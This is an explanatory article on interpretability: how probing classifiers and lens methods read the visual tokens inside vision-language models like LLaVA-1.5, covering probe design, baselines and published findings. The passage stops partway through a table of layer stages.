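# Probing classifiers for visual tokens, compared with lens methods

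## Visual tokens and the problem of reading them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. For example, it can answer a typed question about the traffic light in a photograph of a street. A common way to build a VLM is to join two existing networks, a vision encoder and a large language model. The encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The language model takes a list of vectors representing words and predicts the next word. A small trained network called a projector converts the encoder's vectors to the size the language model takes as input. The visual tokens are these converted vectors and the later versions of them that the language model computes layer by layer.

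The language model processes visual tokens with the same operations as words, but visual tokens are much harder to interpret. Each word's input vector comes from a fixed table, so anyone with the table can match the vector to its word. Visual tokens have no such table, and nobody designed how they encode the colour of a car or the position of a cup. Researchers have mostly tried to interpret them in one of two ways. Some train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the image from the vector. Others use a lens, which compares the vector with vectors the language model already has for words.

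### From image to language model

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example because its weights are public, its design is simple, and interpretability papers from 2026 still include it among their test models, though current systems are far more capable. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model. It combines the vision encoder of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, with Vicuna-7B, a chat version of Meta's language model LLaMA.

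The image is first resized to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). Each patch starts as 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels, three colours each) and leaves the encoder as a vector $v_i$ of 1,024 numbers. The encoder is a transformer, a network whose layers let positions exchange information through a weighted averaging step called attention. In the encoder, any patch can draw on any other, so the vector for a patch of car door may already contain information about the rest of the street.

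The projector then handles each of the 576 vectors separately, with the same weights every time:

$$p_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 v_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are trained weights, and GELU is a fixed smooth function applied to each number separately. The output $p_i$ has $d = 4096$ numbers, the width of Vicuna-7B. The first LLaVA, presented a few months earlier in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used a single matrix instead.

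The prompt contains a placeholder where the image belongs. The software swaps the placeholder for the 576 projected vectors, looks up a vector for each piece of text around it, and passes the whole sequence to the language model. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) notes, and each of them adds two terms to the vector at every position:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

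The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of visual token $i$ at layer $l$, where $i$ runs over the image positions from 1 to 576 and $l$ runs from 0, the projector's output, to 32. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention and brings in information from other positions, while $f_i^{(l)}$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on position $i$ alone. One image yields 576 × 33 = 19,008 hidden-state vectors, or about 78 million numbers. These counts differ by model, and Google's PaliGemma, for example, turns an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 visual tokens.

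For small objects, $h_i^{(l)}$ seems to be roughly a description of patch $i$. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, overwrote some of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens with an average vector computed from 50,000 images, then prompted the model to describe the picture. When they overwrote only the tokens on an object, about 13 of the 576, the object disappeared from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it before. When they also overwrote the immediately neighbouring tokens, about 33 in all, this rose to 72%. So the information about an object is in the tokens on it and those close around it. Overwriting the few tokens with unusually large norms, which earlier work had suspected of storing a summary of the whole image, removed the object from only 5% of the descriptions. The pictures were simple and selected to contain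 one small object of the target kind, so the result may not carry over to crowded scenes or to properties of the scene as a whole.

### Why a visual token need not match any word

Two matrices connect the language model's vectors to its vocabulary. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one row of $d$ numbers for each vocabulary item, and a word (or a fragment of one) enters the model as its row. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ also has one row per item and is used to predict the next word. The score of item $t$ is the inner product of row $t$ with the rescaled final hidden state at the last position, and the item with the highest score is the model's top prediction. Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*, the settings file in one public copy of the model, specifies a vocabulary of 32,064 items, including a few placeholders, and keeps the two matrices separate, so a word's input and output rows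 are different vectors.

A projected visual token has the same length as a row of $W_E$, but no term in the original LLaVA's training loss rewards closeness to the vector for "car" or any other word. In the first stage of training, the encoder and the language model stayed frozen while the projector trained on 595,000 images with captions. In the second stage, the language model's weights changed too. Both stages computed the loss only on the words of the answer, so a projector output lowered the loss if it helped the language model produce the right answer. Liu and colleagues describe the first stage as aligning the image features with the word embeddings, which suggests that the projector translates patches into words, but the loss does not require this.

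The projector in LLaVA-1.5 turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so its possible outputs form a surface of at most 1,024 dimensions inside a 4,096-dimensional space. The word vectors came from training on text before the projector existed, so there is no reason to expect them to lie on that surface.

Images also vary in ways that a vocabulary does not. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) points out that no two photographed bananas have exactly the same shade of yellow, whereas the vector for "yellow" is a single point. A patch can also show several things at once. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) squeezed objects and printed text into single patches and found that one visual token could hold an object's identity, colour and shape along with some lettering, a combination that no single row of $W_E$ represents.

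Researchers disagree about how close visual tokens are to word vectors in practice. Neo and colleagues, relying on earlier work, treat the projector's outputs as meaningless when decoded through the vocabulary, and add that these outputs typically have much larger norms than text tokens. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that projected features start out nearly orthogonal to the text embeddings. This is a weaker claim than it may sound, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a typical cosine of about 1/64 in size. In a study by Fan and colleagues, about 60% of the visual tokens lay near the text embeddings and varied with the image. The other 40% or so hardly changed from one image to the next, and removing them did not hurt performance, so they may encode nothing about the particular image.

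### What an image position cannot contain

Vicuna, like most language models, uses a causal mask, so position $i$ can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The attention step enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position, which sets its weight to zero. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation page gives LLaVA-1.5's prompt format, in which the image comes before the question.

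The visual tokens therefore contain no information about the question at any layer. At layer 0 they come from the projector, whose only input is the image. At layer 1 each visual token combines vectors from its own and earlier positions, none of which depend on the question. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to layer 32. Text before the image, such as a general instruction to the assistant, can affect the visual tokens, but its effect is the same whatever the user asks.

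This makes visual tokens easier to study than most hidden states. A researcher can compute them once per image and reuse them for any question. And if a classifier recovers the colour of a car from them, a question that mentioned cars or colours cannot have helped it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to study why VLMs err. Suppose the traffic light is red and the model answers "green". Either the visual tokens never contained the evidence that it was red, or they did and the model failed to use it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading the hidden states.

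Image tokens are unaffected by the text only if the image comes first in the prompt and the mask is causal, and some systems lack one or the other. During training of the original LLaVA, the first question was placed randomly before or after the image, and an image that follows a question can absorb information about it. In PaliGemma, Shanbhag and colleagues measured an average attention weight of 0.00036 from image positions to the text after them, compared with 0.00065 between image positions. A causal mask would have made the first figure zero. Anyone who probes such a model has to keep the prompt fixed or check that the text does not account for the probe's results.

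### Readouts from outside and from inside

The question of what $h_i^{(l)}$ encodes is of more than technical interest because the projector does so little. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained nine VLMs by updating only the projector's weights. A GPT-4o-based judge gave their captions 6.0 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, a fully trained commercial model. The nine VLMs' language models had learned from text alone, yet they could make reasonable use of vectors from a vision encoder, and it is not obvious what in those vectors allowed this.

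One way to read visual tokens is with a probe trained on labeled images. A researcher records the VLM's hidden states on images where the property of interest is known, then trains the probe to predict the property from those states while the VLM stays frozen. If the probe does well on new images, the property is decodable, meaning that some readout can predict it from the hidden state. *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) applied this method to the open model Molmo, training a separate small network for every token position at every layer to predict properties such as the most common object in the image. The same design on LLaVA-1.5-7B would need 18,432 probes for each property, excluding layer 0. This kind of readout is external because its weights are learned from the labels and the VLM supplies only the input.

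The alternative is to take the readout from the model. The language model already has tens of thousands of vectors with words attached, in $W_E$ and $W_U$, and it produces more whenever it processes a sentence. A lens finds the vectors that best match $h_i^{(l)}$ and reports their words as a description. The researcher need not choose a property beforehand or train anything, and the result is words from an open vocabulary instead of labels from a fixed list. The readout is intrinsic in that its weights belong to the model, but this does not imply that the model performs the same comparison when it answers a question.

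Probing classifiers and lens methods are closely related. Krojer and colleagues describe lenses built on $W_E$ or $W_U$ as unsupervised linear probes that use a matrix from the model instead of training a new one. Some methods combine the two. For example, Veikherman and colleagues rank vocabulary items with $W_U$, as a lens does, and then train a logistic regression on the ranks with labelled images.

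### Three complaints against probes

People who favour lenses, or other readouts taken from the model, commonly object that a probe is a separate classifier added afterwards, so a correct prediction of "red" is the classifier's success. De Senneville and colleagues argue that a probe shows that a concept is linearly decodable, but not whether the model uses that direction for anything. A property could be present in $h_i^{(l)}$ as a by-product of the vision encoder's training and have no effect on any answer.

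De Senneville and colleagues note that a probe also needs labelled images for each concept and covers only the classes in its training set. A probe trained to detect blue cannot detect yellow, even if the model stores both in the same way. When Veikherman and colleagues used linear probes as a baseline, they needed a separate classifier for each attribute value at each layer, and could not apply these classifiers to values outside the training data. Both groups were proposing their own methods as improvements on probes, which is a reason to check how large the burden is in practice.

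The third complaint is that a probe does not show how visual tokens relate to the language model's embedding space. Its label and accuracy do not show whether the visual token for a patch of car lies close to the vector for "car", close to the vector for some other word, or far from all of them. This relation matters to Krojer and colleagues because they want to know why a model trained on text can take in visual tokens so readily. They judge the existing evidence from training-based methods, including probes, to be inconclusive on whether visual tokens are interpretable at all.

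## How a probe on visual tokens is trained and scored

Probes are older than VLMs. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached small linear classifiers to the layers of image classification networks. They compared these probes to thermometers because each one measures the network at one location without changing it. In ResNet-50, which classifies photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong on 99% of the validation images. The error fell almost steadily from block to block and reached 31% at the last one.

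A linear probe measures how easily a very simple classifier can extract a property from a layer's output. This can improve from layer to layer even as the total information shrinks. Each layer of the network computes its output from the previous layer's output, so no layer can add information about the photograph, and anything the last layer contains about a lion was already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with an image file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person can quickly spot the lion only in the picture.

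The limit applies to all 576 visual tokens taken together, but a single token can gain information from other patches through attention. If a probe on single tokens does better at layer 10 than at layer 5, the property may have become easier to extract, or attention may have brought in evidence for it from elsewhere in the image.

### The parts of a probing experiment

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the use of probes on language models and defined the parts of an experiment in a notation that carries over to VLMs. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, after training on an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$. Its layer $l$ produces the representation $f_l(x)$. A probe is a second function,

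$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z},$$

which predicts a property $z$ from that representation. The researcher trains and evaluates $g$ on a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P = \{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$ and reports a performance measure, such as accuracy, written $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$.

For LLaVA-1.5, $x$ is an image with a prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the text of the answer, and $\mathcal{D}_O$ contains the captions and instructions the model was trained on. The representation $f_l(x)$ contains the hidden states $h_1^{(l)}, \ldots, h_{576}^{(l)}$, and $z$ might be the kind of object shown in a patch. All four arguments of PERF affect the score. A claim that "layer 12 encodes colour with 85% accuracy" omits two of them, the probe and the set of labelled images, and changing either could change the accuracy for the same layer.

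### Choosing the property and the unit

A researcher first decides which property the probe will predict and which vector or vectors it will receive. The choice of vectors determines what a good score means.

The most direct approach is to probe each visual token separately. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) trained LLaVA-type models and probed them for semantic segmentation, which means assigning every part of an image to a class such as "wall" or "floor". For each token, their probe predicts one of the 150 classes in ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with hand-drawn outlines. Because each token has a fixed place in the image, the 576 predictions form a 24 by 24 map, which they enlarge to the original resolution and compare with the outlines.

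In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of patches to predict whether both lie on the same object. A probe on single patches could label two neighbouring cars correctly without showing where one ends and the other begins. They studied vision encoders, including CLIP, without a language model, but the same design works on a VLM's hidden states.

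For properties of the whole image, such as whether it shows a kitchen, researchers usually average the visual tokens. Concatenating all 576 vectors would give the probe about 2.4 million inputs, so a linear probe for 150 classes would need about 354 million weights. Alain and Bengio had the same problem with image networks and pooled each channel over height and width in ResNet-50. However, averaging loses the locations and weakens the signal from small objects. An object that covers 13 of the 576 patches contributes about 2% of the average.

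Finally, a researcher can probe the last text position, from which the model begins its answer. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, did this with LLaVA-1.5, predicting dog breeds from the vector at that position in each of the model's 32 layers. This vector belongs to a text token rather than a visual one. It comes after the image and the question and can draw on both, so a good score shows that information about the breed has reached that position.

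The causal mask also prevents visual tokens from attending to the prompt text that follows them, but the last text position can attend to all of it. If the training prompts mentioned breeds, a probe at that position could read the breed from the wording. Yu and Lee therefore used one question for every training image, which asked whether the image showed an animal, and kept only the images for which the model clearly answered "yes". At test time they varied the wording, and replacing the verb "show" with "feature" lowered the accuracy at layer 13 by about 40%.

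### Labelling the patches

Image collections rarely come with labels for patches. They have bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around objects, or masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. With boxes, a researcher can sort the visual tokens by whether their patches lie inside or outside the box, as Veikherman and colleagues do. This is crude for objects that don't fill their box, such as bicycles, because much of the box shows the background.

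Masks allow a finer rule. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), a study of why VLMs describe objects that are not there, assigns to each visual token the class that covers most of its patch:

$$c(i) = \arg\max_{c} |\Omega_i \cap S_c|$$

*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* uses $\Omega_i$ for the pixels of patch $i$ and $S_c$ for the pixels of class $c$. In LLaVA-1.5 a patch has 196 pixels. If 80 of them show a car, 70 show road and 46 show sky, the rule labels the patch "car" because car covers the most pixels, although the other 116 pixels show something else.

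Patches that contain more than one class are common along the edges of objects, and they limit the score a probe can reach for reasons unrelated to the VLM. If a patch is partly road but labeled as another class, a probe that predicts "road" is wrong only because of the labeling convention. Researchers can drop mixed patches from the data, but this makes the task easier, and the score no longer applies to the whole image.

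### Storing and standardising the hidden states

The researcher then runs every image through the VLM once and stores the hidden states, which is much faster than rerunning the model each time the probe needs them. The VLM's weights stay frozen because, if they changed along with the probe's, the VLM might learn to encode the property during the experiment, and the score would no longer describe the original model.

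It is wise to put the stored vectors on a common scale before training, because visual tokens vary greatly in norm. A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens had larger norms than text tokens in all nine VLMs they had trained, often by a factor of 10 to 100. They also plotted the entries of the visual token with the largest norm in each model. The values roughly followed a bell curve, so the large norm came from the whole vector rather than a few extreme entries. The standard deviation of these entries depended heavily on the language model, at about 10 to 20 in the models built on OLMo-7B and roughly 1,700 to 11,000 in those built on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

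The gap is smaller in some public models. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured an average norm of 39.96 for LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens as they leave the projector and 1.08 for its text embeddings, a ratio of 37. For GLM-4.1V, the figures were 4.58 and 0.80, a ratio of less than 6. In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation of the visual norms was 45.58, larger than their average, so a minority of visual tokens must have far larger norms than the rest. Norms also tend to grow with depth, because each layer adds to the vector and the model rescales only the copy that it feeds into the next computation.

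Longer hidden states can make a linear probe harder to train, even though they don't change what it can predict. If every hidden state became 37 times longer, weights 37 times smaller would give exactly the same predictions. But in plain gradient descent, one training step on a hidden state $h$ changes the probe's scores for that state by an amount proportional to $\|h\|^2$. For a vector 37 times longer, the change is about 1,400 times larger, so a step size that works well for text could make training on visual tokens unstable.

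Many researchers also add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. A probe needs only small weights when its input vectors have large norms, so the same penalty hardly restrains it. Since norms grow with depth, a probe's apparent improvement from one layer to the next could come partly from the penalty's weaker effect.

Standardising removes most of this. For each dimension $j$ of a layer's hidden states, the researcher computes the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over the training images and replaces every entry by

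$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The test images go through the same formula with the training images' means and standard deviations, so that the test set does not affect the probe. Standardising does not give visual tokens equal norms, and a token whose norm was ten times that of its neighbours will still stand out. Dividing each vector by its norm would make the norms equal, but would also discard the original norm, which may contain information about the patch.

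### Keeping the patches of an image together

A probe should be scored on data that was not used to train it. It is a mistake to pool the patches from all images (576 visual tokens per image) and set aside a random fifth for testing, because patches from the same image are not independent. The chance that all eight neighbours of an inner test patch also land in the test set is about 1 in 390,000, so almost every test patch has a neighbour in the training set, often on the same object and with the same label.

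An extreme, invented example shows how splitting patches at random inflates the score. Suppose the hidden states contain no general signal for "car", and each object in each photograph has its own dimension. In the first photograph, every car patch has the hidden state (1, 0, 0, 0) and every road patch has (0, 1, 0, 0). In the second, the car patches have (0, 0, 1, 0) and the road patches have (0, 0, 0, 1). A linear probe trained on patches from both photographs can learn the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) for "car", which classify every patch correctly, so it scores 100% on the test patches.

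In a third photograph, the car and the road would occupy two further dimensions. Those dimensions were zero throughout training, so the probe's weights on them stay at their starting value of zero, and it gives every new patch the same score. If half the patches show a car, its accuracy is 50%, because it has only memorised the two cars and two stretches of road it was trained on. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 2,048 such photographs, so even a fairly large dataset would not expose the problem.

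Real hidden states contain general signals as well as such peculiarities, so the inflation is smaller. But they still group by image region. When Wu and colleagues plotted the 576 visual tokens of one photograph at layer 20, the patches of floor, ceiling, wall and building formed separate clusters. If the data were split by patch, the training set would include most of the patches in a test patch's cluster, along with their labels.

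The remedy is to assign whole images to either training or testing, as the standard splits of datasets such as ADE20K do. Frames from the same video should also stay together. Some questions need a stricter split. *COMiT* (2026), which introduces a way to convert images into short sequences of tokens, tests its tokens on photographs that contain two kinds of object. The training and test sets contain the same kinds of object, but each pair appears in only one set. A probe that had learned to predict "fork" wherever there is a knife would fail this test.

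### Training a linear probe

A linear probe has one weight vector $w_c$ and one bias $b_c$ for each class $c$. It computes a score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ for every class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c(h) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot h + b_{c'})}$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct class $z_n$ of each of the $N$ training examples:

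$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{z_n}(h_n)$$

With the 150 classes of ADE20K and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 614,550 weights and biases. Alain and Bengio point out that minimising this loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Two researchers with the same data and settings should therefore get nearly the same predictions.

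In an invented example of scoring, each hidden state has two numbers, already standardised, and the two classes are "car" and "road". Training has produced $w_{\text{car}} = (1, 0.5)$, $b_{\text{car}} = -0.5$, $w_{\text{road}} = (-1, -0.5)$ and $b_{\text{road}} = 0.5$. The researcher applies this probe to six patches from images that were not used in training.

| Patch | Hidden state | True class | Car score | Road score | Probability of car | Prediction |
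|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 1.0) | car | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.95 | car |
| B | (0.2, 0.4) | car | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | road |
| C | (−1.0, 0.2) | road | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.06 | road |
| D | (−0.6, −0.8) | road | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | road |
| E | (0.1, −1.2) | road | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 | road |
| F | (−0.4, 0.6) | road | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.23 | road |

For patch A, the car score is 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The probe classifies five of the six patches correctly, an accuracy of 83%, and misses one of the two car patches. Because four of the six patches are road, a rule that ignores the hidden states and always predicts "road" would reach 67%. The probe's accuracy is 17 percentage points above this majority baseline.

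Accuracy can be high even when results on rare classes are poor, so Wu and colleagues mainly report mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this measure divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either covers, then averages over the classes. In the example, counting patches as area, the overlap is one patch out of two for "car" and four out of five for "road", which gives an mIoU of 0.65. The rule that always predicts "road" gets 0 for "car" and 0.67 for "road", which gives an mIoU of 0.33.

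### What a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe adds up evidence from separate dimensions, so it can fail when a property depends on how two dimensions combine. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 for a banana and −1 for a cherry, and the second is 1 for yellow and −1 for red. The fruit has its usual colour at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but not at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To detect this, a two-class linear probe would have to give the first two points positive scores and the last two negative scores. But when the scores in each pair are added, the weights cancel and leave twice the bias, so the two totals can't have opposite signs.

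A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with at least one intermediate layer, can detect whether a fruit has its usual colour. One intermediate unit computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, -h_1 - h_2)$. Their sum is 2 when the fruit has its usual colour and 0 when it does not. A linear probe would score no better than chance on a balanced set of such fruit, even though the hidden state contains the information.

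Whether two patches match is a problem of the same form. Li, Salehi and colleagues first tried a linear probe on pairs, which adds the scores of the two patches $x$ and $y$. They then tried a quadratic one, which multiplies entries of one patch by entries of the other:

$$g_{\text{lin}}(x, y) = \sigma(Wx + Wy + b), \qquad g_{\text{quad}}(x, y) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ project each patch onto a few dimensions before the comparison. On DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder trained without captions or labels, the quadratic probe did better than the linear one from the middle layers onward and reached an accuracy of 90.2%. It also did better than a probe that first assigned each patch to an object, discarding whatever did not fit the categories, and then compared the assignments.

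Attention pooling addresses the difficulty that the relevant patches may be anywhere in the image. In its simplest form, the probe has a trained vector $q$ and computes a weighted average of the visual tokens:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{576} \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_i)}{\sum_{k} \exp(q \cdot h_k)}$$

A linear classifier then reads $\bar{h}$. If the vectors for traffic lights have a large inner product with $q$, they receive most of the weight even when they cover only a few patches, whereas a plain average would give them very little. *COMiT* uses a stronger version with two layers of self-attention, which also let the tokens exchange information before classification, because the evidence for a class may be spread over several tokens with no fixed position.

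Belinkov describes a disagreement about how complex a probe should be. Some researchers prefer linear probes because a complex one may construct features that the original model never uses. Others argue for the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation contains. Both positions seem reasonable, since they concern different questions. A linear probe gives a conservative estimate of what is easy to extract, and Wu and colleagues accept that theirs may underestimate what the hidden states could support. With an MLP or an attention probe, there is more reason to check how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise, for instance by training it on random labels.

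### Comparing layers and baselines

Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer, with the same images, labels and settings, and plot the score against depth. For LLaVA-1.5 this means 33 probes per property, counting the projector's output as layer 0. Wu and colleagues also train a probe on the vision encoder's output, which lets them separate what the encoder had already made available from what the projector and the language model changed.

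A curve like this should still be compared with baselines. The majority baseline is essential when classes are unequal, as they nearly always are in photographs. In the data of Li, Salehi and colleagues, most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Their probe reached 82.9% on CLIP, about 10 points above that baseline.

A raw-input baseline is the same probe trained on the pixels instead of the hidden states. For single patches in LLaVA-1.5, its input would be the patch's 588 colour values. This baseline is hard to beat for a property like colour, which is nearly explicit in the pixels. If a probe predicts "red" no better from a hidden state than from the patch's pixels, the result shows only that the VLM preserved the information. The pixels of one patch should be of little use for predicting a property like "kitchen", so a large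 gain over the baseline would be more interesting there.

The probe can also be compared with one trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Alain and Bengio found that this baseline can be surprisingly strong. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network had been trained. Belinkov also describes "skylines", which estimate the best achievable score, for example from people or from a model trained directly on the task. For ADE20K, a segmentation network could provide the skyline.

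None of these baselines catches every shortcut. In street scenes, position alone predicts a good deal because the sky is at the top and the road at the bottom, so it makes sense to also train a probe on only the row and column of each patch. Distance can be a similar shortcut when a probe judges whether two patches belong to the same object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) points out that patches drawn from one object tend to lie near each other, which lets a probe reach a high score just by measuring distance. The paper found two weaknesses that average accuracy over all pairs would not have shown. With object size held fixed, the probe linked two patches of the same object mostly when they were close together. It was also worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes.

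## What probes have found in vision-language models

Published results seem to disagree about how much information visual tokens contain. In some experiments, a simple readout recovers visual properties from them at almost every layer of the language model, while in others, probes on the same kind of vector do no better than chance. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the labels depended on, which positions the probe received and how the researchers combined the vectors.

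### Six visual tasks

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs with their own vision encoders. The four encoders were CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from images paired with text, DINOv2, and a network trained to classify photographs. Each passed its output to the language model Vicuna through its own projector. The encoders stayed frozen while the projectors were trained, so the encoder inside each VLM was identical to the stand-alone one.

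The six tasks were multiple-choice and needed little knowledge beyond the pictures. In three of them, a dot marked a point in one image, and the model had to choose the matching dot out of four in a second image. The match could be the same body part on another animal (semantic correspondence), the same spot under different light or from another angle (low-level matching), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). In the other three, the model had to say which of two objects was closer to the camera, which of two paintings shared the style of a third, or which of three or four pictures showed a different object from the rest.

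The VLMs answered typed questions. To read the encoders directly, Fu and colleagues trained a probe for only one task, depth. The probe was a decoder called DPT, which is far more complex than a linear probe. It was trained on indoor scenes with known depths to predict a depth map from vectors in four of the encoder's layers. The researchers then averaged the predicted depth inside each of the two objects' boxes and compared the averages.

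The other five readouts had no trained weights. For the tasks with dots, Fu and colleagues took the encoder's vector $u$ at each dot and chose the option most similar to the reference:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A, B, C, D\}} \frac{u_{\text{REF}} \cdot u_k}{\|u_{\text{REF}}\|\,\|u_k\|}$$

To compare art styles, they collected the patch vectors of each painting as the columns of a matrix $F$ and computed $G = FF^\top$. Each entry of $G$ is the product of two features, summed over all patches, so $G$ records which features occur together but not where. They chose the painting whose $G$ was closest to the reference's. To find the odd object out, they compared one summary vector per image and picked the image least similar to the others.

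The table gives accuracies in percent for two of the encoders and the VLMs built on them.

| Task | Readout of the encoder | Chance | DINOv2 readout | VLM with DINOv2 | CLIP readout | VLM with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | Similarity of patches | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Low-level matching | Similarity of patches | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Object affordance | Similarity of patches | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
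| Depth | Trained probe (DPT) | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Art style | Similarity of $G$ matrices | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Odd object out | Similarity of summary vectors | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

The readout did better than the VLM on every task with every encoder. Averaged over the four encoders, the gap ranged from about 15 points on semantic correspondence to about 45 on low-level matching. Comparison with a blank image undercuts the VLMs' apparent partial success on depth. The VLM with CLIP scored 62.3% with the picture and 61.8% without it. It may have guessed from the question, which names the two objects, since some kinds of object may tend to be closer to the camera.

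The encoder results are also mixed. On object affordance, the SigLIP readout scored 24.8%, which is chance level. A trained probe might have found more information, because the readout compares vectors by similarity and can only use their dominant features.

The readouts also had an advantage on the tasks with dots, because Fu and colleagues located the dots beforehand and took the vectors at those coordinates, whereas a VLM had to find the dots and their letters in the picture. Some of the VLM's errors may therefore be failures to find the options. The fine-tuning results of Fu and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Training the language model on 5,000 examples of a task generally helped more than training the same number of weights in the encoder or projector, and on the tasks with dots, training the language model increased attention to the marked points and their labels.

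The gap also appeared in three more widely used VLMs, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose encoders had been trained for use inside a VLM. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may be a different size in newer ones.

### The same comparisons inside the language model

Fu and colleagues tested whether the poor answers arise because the projector or the language model destroys the relevant information. For the three tasks with dots and the art style task, they repeated their comparisons on the visual tokens as they left the projector and after each layer of the language model. Accuracy stayed close to the encoder's through most of the network, and for one encoder, accuracy on art style improved in the later layers.

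None of the four readouts is a trained probe, although Fu and colleagues' poster describes this as probing the representations at every layer. The result is stronger than a probe's in one way, because no classifier could have learned the task from labels, but it is also narrower. If the visual token on one cat's ear resembles the token on another cat's ear more than it resembles the tokens on its paws, the comparison matches the two ears without identifying either as an ear. The comparison uses no word vectors, so it is not a lens method.

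As Fu and colleagues point out, a successful readout shows that the information is still there, but it may be there even if the readout fails. The language model could have stored it in a form that cosine similarity misses.

The exception is the last layer. With DINOv2, accuracy on object affordance and art style fell sharply there, and accuracy on low-level matching fell somewhat with all the encoders. Fu and colleagues suggest that the language model switches from preserving visual features to producing an answer. However, in a model like LLaVA-1.5, the last layer's output at an image position cannot affect the answer. Attention in layer 32 uses the hidden states from layer 31, no later layer uses the output of layer 32, and the model predicts its answer only from text positions. A study that probed only the last layer would therefore underestimate the visual information available to the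 language model.

### Dog breeds at the last text position

Yu and Lee trained their dog-breed probes with a single question about animals, then tested them with three kinds of altered question. The first changed only the wording, for example "picture" instead of "image". The second replaced "animal" with "plane", which changes the correct answer from yes to no. The third kept the question but asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no.

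From the layers at which each change lowered the accuracy, Yu and Lee inferred four stages in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Layers | Effect on the probes | Inferred stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Changing the question makes little difference | Visual grounding |
| 5–11 | Small changes of wording lower accuracy | Lexical integration |
| 12–15 | Accuracy recovers when only the answer format differs | Semantic reasoning |
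| 16–32 | Accuracy falls again when the answer format differs | Answer formatting |

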